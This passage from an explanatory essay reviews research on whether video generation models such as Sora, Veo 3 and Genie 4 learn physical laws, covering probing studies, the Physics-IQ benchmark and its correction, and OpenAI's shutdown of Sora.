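seconds. A ball moving at 0.5 metres per second should take two seconds to pass a box one metre wide, which is 48 frames at 24 frames per second. An experimenter could give the model only the opening frames, so that no later frame reveals the answer, and then vary the width from 0.5 to 2 metres and the speed from 0.25 to 1 metre per second. The correct delay then runs from half a second to eight seconds. If the model tracks the ball, its delays should follow $w/v$, including for combinations far from anything in its training data. If it copies a pattern, they should bunch around the familiar second or so.

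A harder version puts a wall behind the box, tall enough that its top is visible. The ball should now hit the wall and stay hidden, although in the familiar pattern it comes out.

IntPhys uses a similar idea. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) describes one IntPhys violation in which an object disappears behind a screen and reappears in a different place. But IntPhys only requires the model to react differently to the impossible clip, not to work out where the object should be.

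Even good timing wouldn't show how the model arrived at it. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internals, which outsiders couldn't do with Sora because OpenAI didn't release its weights. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a property from the network's internal values. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) notes that by 2023 probes had found information about depth inside image diffusion models.

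Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, tested whether the internal states of three open video diffusion models distinguish physically possible clips from impossible ones. They took clips of both kinds from IntPhys and a second benchmark, ran each model's generation process backward from the finished clip to noise, and recorded the model's internal states along the way. A linear probe then used those states to classify each clip as possible or impossible. With the best model, WAN-1.3B, the probe averaged 81.27% accuracy, against 71.36% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed latents alone scored 50%, which is chance, so the signal came from the transformer, even though it was trained only to remove noise.

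This weakens LeCun's contrast between generating and understanding. It is compatible with the earlier IntPhys result because the methods differ. V-JEPA's 98% came from its own prediction errors, whereas Esmati and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled clips and had it judge each clip alone. They also trained a readout on clips of a thrown ball, which recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting speed nearly as well. A model would need the speed, among other things, to time the ball behind the box.

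A probe can read information from a network that the network itself may not use. Esmati and colleagues tested this by adding noise to one layer of WAN at a time as it generated video. Plausibility, as judged by their probe, fell most when they added noise around the third to fifth layers, but the probe read physics best from layer 22.

Results also depend on the probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA models scored roughly 43 to 48% on one benchmark with linear probes and above 93% with probes that could compare moments in time. The higher scores may partly reflect physics computed by the probe rather than encoded in the model.

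The most convincing experiment would combine both approaches. A researcher could find the numbers that seem to encode the ball's speed, increase them while the ball is behind the box, and see whether it comes out sooner.

### What still divides the two sides

Much of the dispute is about whether scaling teaches video models physical rules that hold in new situations. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* that a model that has learned the true law should predict correctly in cases it has never seen. OpenAI expects scaling to achieve this and Marcus expects it not to, while LeCun thinks video can teach such rules but that predicting pixels is a bad way to learn them. Esmati and colleagues' results make it harder to say that these models contain no physics, but a probe that can distinguish possible clips from impossible ones doesn't show that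 the model would correctly predict motion at a new speed.

Someone could expect Sora's successors to time the ball perfectly and still doubt that a simulator would bring general intelligence. Marcus called Sora "a distraction" as a route to AGI, because he thinks a world model must also let a system reason about the things in it. LeCun rejects the term AGI. He told Manyika that human intelligence is specialised, since a $30 gadget can beat us at chess. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, and he thinks they will need a world model to do it. But a world model only predicts what an action would lead to, so the machine would also need a goal and a way to search for actions that reach it.

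## Later tests of video models and OpenAI's turn to language models

In their 2024 paper *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tested whether more scale teaches a video model rules that hold in new situations, which the Sora report had not done. Their models were much smaller than Sora. They made all of the training videos themselves, because nobody can say exactly which situations are new to a model trained on internet video.

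### Extrapolating from simple motion

The videos showed coloured balls in two dimensions. In one set a ball moved at constant speed, in another two balls collided without losing energy, and in a third a ball fell along a parabola. The models followed Sora's design and learned from nothing but these videos. Each model received the first three frames of a clip, which is enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest. Software then located the balls in the generated frames and calculated the average error in their velocity:

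$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v_t^i-\hat v_t^i\right|.$$

Here $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ the set of usable frames, $v_t^i$ the velocity of ball $i$ in the generated video at time $t$, and $\hat v_t^i$ its correct velocity.

The researchers increased the training data from 30,000 videos to 3 million and the model from 22.5 million parameters to 310 million. This worked very well for speeds and sizes within the training range. The error for a ball moving at constant speed fell from 0.022 to 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the software's imprecision produces even on a perfect video.

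Outside the training range, the largest of these models had an error of 0.427 with the most data, about 36 times its error inside the range. More data didn't reliably reduce the error. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training data grew tenfold at each step. A model with 456 million parameters did no better.

The models seemed to imitate the closest training example instead of applying a rule. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball reverse direction partway. A model trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball, because it gave colour more weight than shape.

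Scale helped much more with new combinations of familiar things. For this test, Kang and colleagues used eight types of object, such as bars and jars, and put four in each video, for 70 possible combinations. They held back ten combinations for testing. When they increased the number of training combinations from 6 to 60, the share of generated videos that people judged physically implausible fell from 67% to 10%. Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the amount of data grew along with its variety, and the improvement may be due more to variety. This result supports OpenAI's forecast, because the pirate ships in a coffee cup were also a new combination of familiar things, and the internet has plenty of variety.

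The study concludes that scaling alone is insufficient for video models to uncover fundamental physical laws. Its evidence comes from small models, each trained on one narrow kind of motion. Internet video includes balls rolling at nearly every ordinary speed, so fewer cases fall outside the range of a model trained on it. Such a model might be a useful simulator without having learned the physical laws, but it would fail where its training data is thin, and a user can't easily tell where that is.

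### Predicting filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues tested video models on footage of real objects. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, consists of 66 experiments, such as toppling a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each experiment twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second clips. A model receives the first three seconds of a clip, or only the last frame of those three seconds, and generates the next five seconds. Most models also receive a description of the scene that leaves out the outcome. Otherwise, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, a model might show an apple falling only because the prompt described the fall.

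The main measures compare where things move. Let $M_{\text{real}}$ be the set of pixels where something moves in the real clip and $M_{\text{gen}}$ the same for the generated one. The spatial score is their overlap divided by their combined area:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}}\cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}}\cup M_{\text{gen}}|}.$$

If each set has 100 pixels and 50 of them coincide, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33. Another measure compares the pixels frame by frame, so timing counts too. Two more account for the amount of movement and how closely the pixels match. Two real takes of the same experiment had an average spatial score of only 0.678, because dominoes fall slightly differently each time. The benchmark therefore treats the agreement between real takes as a perfect score of 100.

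In January 2025 the best of eight model versions, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. The first Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. When asked to pick the generated clip from a pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that can analyse video, correctly identified Sora's only 55.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. This supports Marcus's point that a model can capture how the world looks without capturing how it works. Motamed and colleagues also found no significant correlation between realism and physics across the models, but with eight data points only a correlation above about 0.7 would have been significant.

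Sora's score reflects more than its physics, though. It often cut to a different shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, which ruins any frame-by-frame comparison. Sora reached about 20% of the ceiling for where things move but only 9% once timing counted as well, while VideoPoet got about 30% on both. VideoPoet was also given three seconds of video, whereas Sora got a single frame, which doesn't show how fast a ball is rolling. The extra footage explains only part of the gap, since VideoPoet still scored 20.3 from a single frame.

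Physics-IQ compared models from different companies without varying the size of any one model, so it can't show what scaling does. Motamed and colleagues left that question open but were optimistic, because language models had learned grammar just by predicting text.

Those scores are now nearly two years old. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the benchmark itself and then ran six newer models on it, including Sora 2. Of the 198 clips used as the reference, 69 came with unclear or wrong descriptions, and 59 contained movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. The team rewrote the descriptions to suit each model, removed the irrelevant movement from the scoring, and gave every experiment equal weight. The new score for experiment $n$ is

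$$s_n=\frac14\left[\min\!\left(1,\frac{r_n^{\text{MSE}}}{v_n^{\text{MSE}}}\right)+\sum_{M}\min\!\left(1,\frac{v_n^{M}}{r_n^{M}}\right)\right].$$

Here $v$ is the model's result, $r$ is the result for two real takes, and $M$ runs over the three overlap measures. MSE measures the difference in pixel values, so lower is better and its fraction is inverted.

These corrections reversed the order of four of the fifteen pairs of models. Sora 2's score rose the most, largely because the new prompts reduced its unwanted camera movement, but it only climbed from sixth place to fifth. It finished behind xAI's Grok Imagine Video and the open models HunyuanVideo 1.5, Wan 2.2 and Nvidia's Cosmos3-N. Rädsch and colleagues also found that Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so results for commercial models depend partly on when they are tested.

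Sora 2 looks better in tests that judge whether a clip is plausible than in tests that compare it with a filmed outcome. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) uses AI models to write questions about what a clip should show and then answer them from the video. Sora 2 scored 0.95 out of 1 for objects, 0.75 for actions and 0.69 for physics. Veo 3, Google DeepMind's video model, scored 0.98, 0.78 and 0.68. Both scored well above Wan 2.1, a later version of which beat Sora 2 on the corrected Physics-IQ.

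So the ranking depends heavily on what counts as physics in the test. A video of a ball rolling off the table to the left may look entirely plausible even though the real ball went right. But automated scoring of plausibility is imperfect too. When GPT-5.5 answered the questions, the correlation between physics scores and human ratings was only 0.48, lower than for objects or actions.

Researchers are still trying to improve the measurements. Motamed and colleagues acknowledged that Physics-IQ's measures are proxies and do not directly quantify any physical phenomenon. *PVBench* (October 2026) addresses this weakness by basing its scores on physical measurements of individual objects.

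*World Models*, a June 2026 survey, concludes that current video models capture statistical regularities, such as objects generally falling downward, but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. That is a fair reading of these results, and OpenAI could accept most of it, because it forecast only that scaling is a promising path. None of the tests of commercial models varies scale while keeping everything else the same, so they can't refute that forecast.

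### Tasks that Veo 3 was not trained for

A general simulator should also be useful for problems its developers didn't have in mind when they trained it. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on Veo 3 in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). Like the Sora team, they compare video models with language models, where one system that people prompt replaced separate systems for separate tasks. They gave Veo an image and an instruction, had it generate an eight-second video, and checked whether the video solved the task. They analysed 18,384 videos.

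Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 twelve attempts at most of the 62 tasks in their broader survey and judged success themselves. The model could show objects floating or sinking, remove objects from a pile in a sensible order and keep track of a scene while the camera zoomed. They treated any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, which is generous, since one success in twelve may be luck. They left physics out of their seven quantitative tests because other benchmarks already covered it.

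The maze test is more informative. The model must generate a video of a red circle sliding along the white path to a green circle, and a program checks whether the red circle crosses a wall. Veo 3 produced at least one correct video in ten attempts for 78% of 5-by-5 mazes, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

Ten attempts make a big difference to these figures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

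$$P_{10}=1-(1-p)^{10}.$$

If all the mazes are equally hard, 78% corresponds to a $p$ of about 14%. Some are surely easier than others, so the true average success rate for a single attempt was probably higher. A low single-attempt rate hardly matters for a maze, because a program can discard the wrong answers, but a robot often has no such checker.

The system also included a language model that rewrites prompts, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably supplied the solution for some tasks, such as Sudoku. So they gave the maze images to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, and it could not solve them reliably. When they wrote the mazes out in text characters, Gemini beat Veo 3 on small ones but fell behind on 9-by-9 grids. Generating the path step by step in a picture seems to help with this kind of problem.

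Veo 3 improved quickly on Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier. The improvement is evidence that progress in video models brings abilities beyond making nice clips. But the newer model may differ from the older one in its data and training method as well as its size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scaling. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. When Veo 3 was asked to complete a random pattern symmetrically, its scores with the best and worst prompts differed by 64 percentage points.

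### Why OpenAI closed Sora

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora to free up computing power for other work, and said the team would continue world simulation research for robotics. According to The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*, this research would continue on a smaller scale, without consumer products. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes the shutdown as part of a cut to "side projects" that needed a lot of server capacity, while xAI and Google were pushing ahead with video. Depue had already left Sora to work on post-training for language models.

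Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a fuller explanation on the Big Technology Podcast. He called Sora an "incredible model" but said it was on "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI did not have enough computing power for both. He described the choice as a matter of "sequencing and timing", not mainly a judgement about which approach mattered more.

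These reasons are about how to use limited chips, and they aren't evidence against the claim that scaling leads to world simulators. A company will drop a project that works if it expects more from using the same chips on another project.

Brockman also said that OpenAI has "definitively answered" whether GPT models can reach AGI, and that it now has a "line of sight" to it. If he is right, AGI doesn't require a video simulator, though a simulator could still be another way to reach AGI or help reach it sooner. But it would be harder to call a simulator a milestone if OpenAI reached AGI without one.

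When the host, Alex Kantrowitz, asked whether OpenAI might be missing something by skipping models like Sora, Brockman replied that "you have to make a bet". This sounds less certain than "definitively answered". He may have meant that the destination was settled and the bet was on the fastest route.

The reasoning models have since provided evidence for his view. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released AI proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and of L = BPL in October 2026. The first is a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems, and the second means that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. OpenAI got correct mathematics without having to simulate a mathematician at a blackboard, which weakens the case for video as a route to abstract reasoning. This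 has little bearing on physical understanding, because a model can prove a theorem without being able to predict where a rolling ball will stop.

LeCun still rejects language models as a route to AGI, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thinks AGI will take further breakthroughs as well as larger language models. Adam Brown, a researcher at the same company, is more optimistic about the current design. According to The Decoder, he compares predicting the next token to biological evolution, a simple rule that produces great complexity when repeated on a massive scale. This comparison isn't specific to text, so it would support video prediction equally well, and it closely resembles what OpenAI said about Sora in 2024.

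The Information has since reported that OpenAI plans to revive Sora. A revival would make more sense if OpenAI closed Sora mainly because chips were scarce than if it had decided that video models were a scientific dead end.

### Acting inside a generated world

Google DeepMind has continued the kind of work on video models that OpenAI cut back. On 27 October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a model for interactive world simulation. A user describes a place or supplies a picture, then moves through the scene while the model generates it in real time, with sound. The user can also type instructions to change the weather or add a character.

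Google makes nearly the same claim for Genie 4 that OpenAI made for Sora. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page calls the ability to explore an unlimited range of realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the company had already used the phrase "stepping stone on the path to AGI" for Genie 3 in August 2025. Google explains its reason more clearly than OpenAI did in 2024, saying that AI agents can train and be tested in such worlds before they act in the real one.

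For this purpose a clip isn't enough. The first Sora turned a caption $c$ into a complete sequence of frames, so what it learned was roughly a probability for whole videos:

$$p(x_1,\ldots,x_T\mid c).$$

An interactive model needs a probability for the next frame, given the frames so far and the actions $a$ that the user or agent has taken:

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\ldots,x_t,a_1,\ldots,a_t).$$

This lets an agent compare actions from the same starting scene. It can push a cup gently, restart, and push it hard to see which push sends it off the table. A collection of clips might contain both outcomes, but the cups, tables and pushes would all differ, and the agent could not rerun a clip with only the push changed.

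An interactive model also can't use later frames as Sora did, because those frames depend on actions the user hasn't taken yet. If the user walks away from a chair and comes back, the model must have kept track of the chair before there was any sign that the user would return.

But acting inside a generated world doesn't fully answer the objection that a model can't learn causes by watching. The agent experiments on the simulator, so if the simulator wrongly learned that heavy cups slide as easily as light ones, only a test with real cups will correct the mistake. *World Models* lists as an open question whether passively watching video is enough to learn a true model of an environment, or whether active interaction or explicit physical grounding is needed.

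Genie 4 still makes the kinds of errors that Marcus found in Sora. Google says that visual details and object permanence can drift, especially in longer sessions or when the user moves around. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, collected examples that viewers had spotted in Google's own footage. A second castle appears as the camera moves, a square tower becomes round, and a motorcyclist acquires a helmet although the prompt specified none. These informal observations don't show how often such errors occur. They also don't show that Genie 4 is no better than Sora, since generating a scene live is a harder task. Popular AI also notes that Google published no repeatable physics test comparing the model's predictions with measured motion.

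Genie 4 is not purely a video model either. Google says that Gemini Omni, its model for generating media, anchors the look and behaviour of the worlds, while other Gemini models supply the complex reasoning that helps keep a simulation coherent. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task and passes the steps as captions to Genie 4, which shows a robot carrying them out. When the robot plays checkers in one example, Gemini chooses which piece to move. The video shows that Genie 4 can depict the move, but a real robot would also need the right grip and force, and the demonstration does not test whether it could learn them in Genie 4's simulation.

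The two companies' approaches partly overlap. Google is using language models for planning and a world simulator for practice, while OpenAI has kept some world simulation research for robotics. Google DeepMind suggests that agents such as SIMA, its game-playing AI, could learn new skills in Genie 4's worlds. Genie 4 currently supports only about a minute of continuous interaction, which is long enough to practise picking up a cup but not clearing a kitchen.
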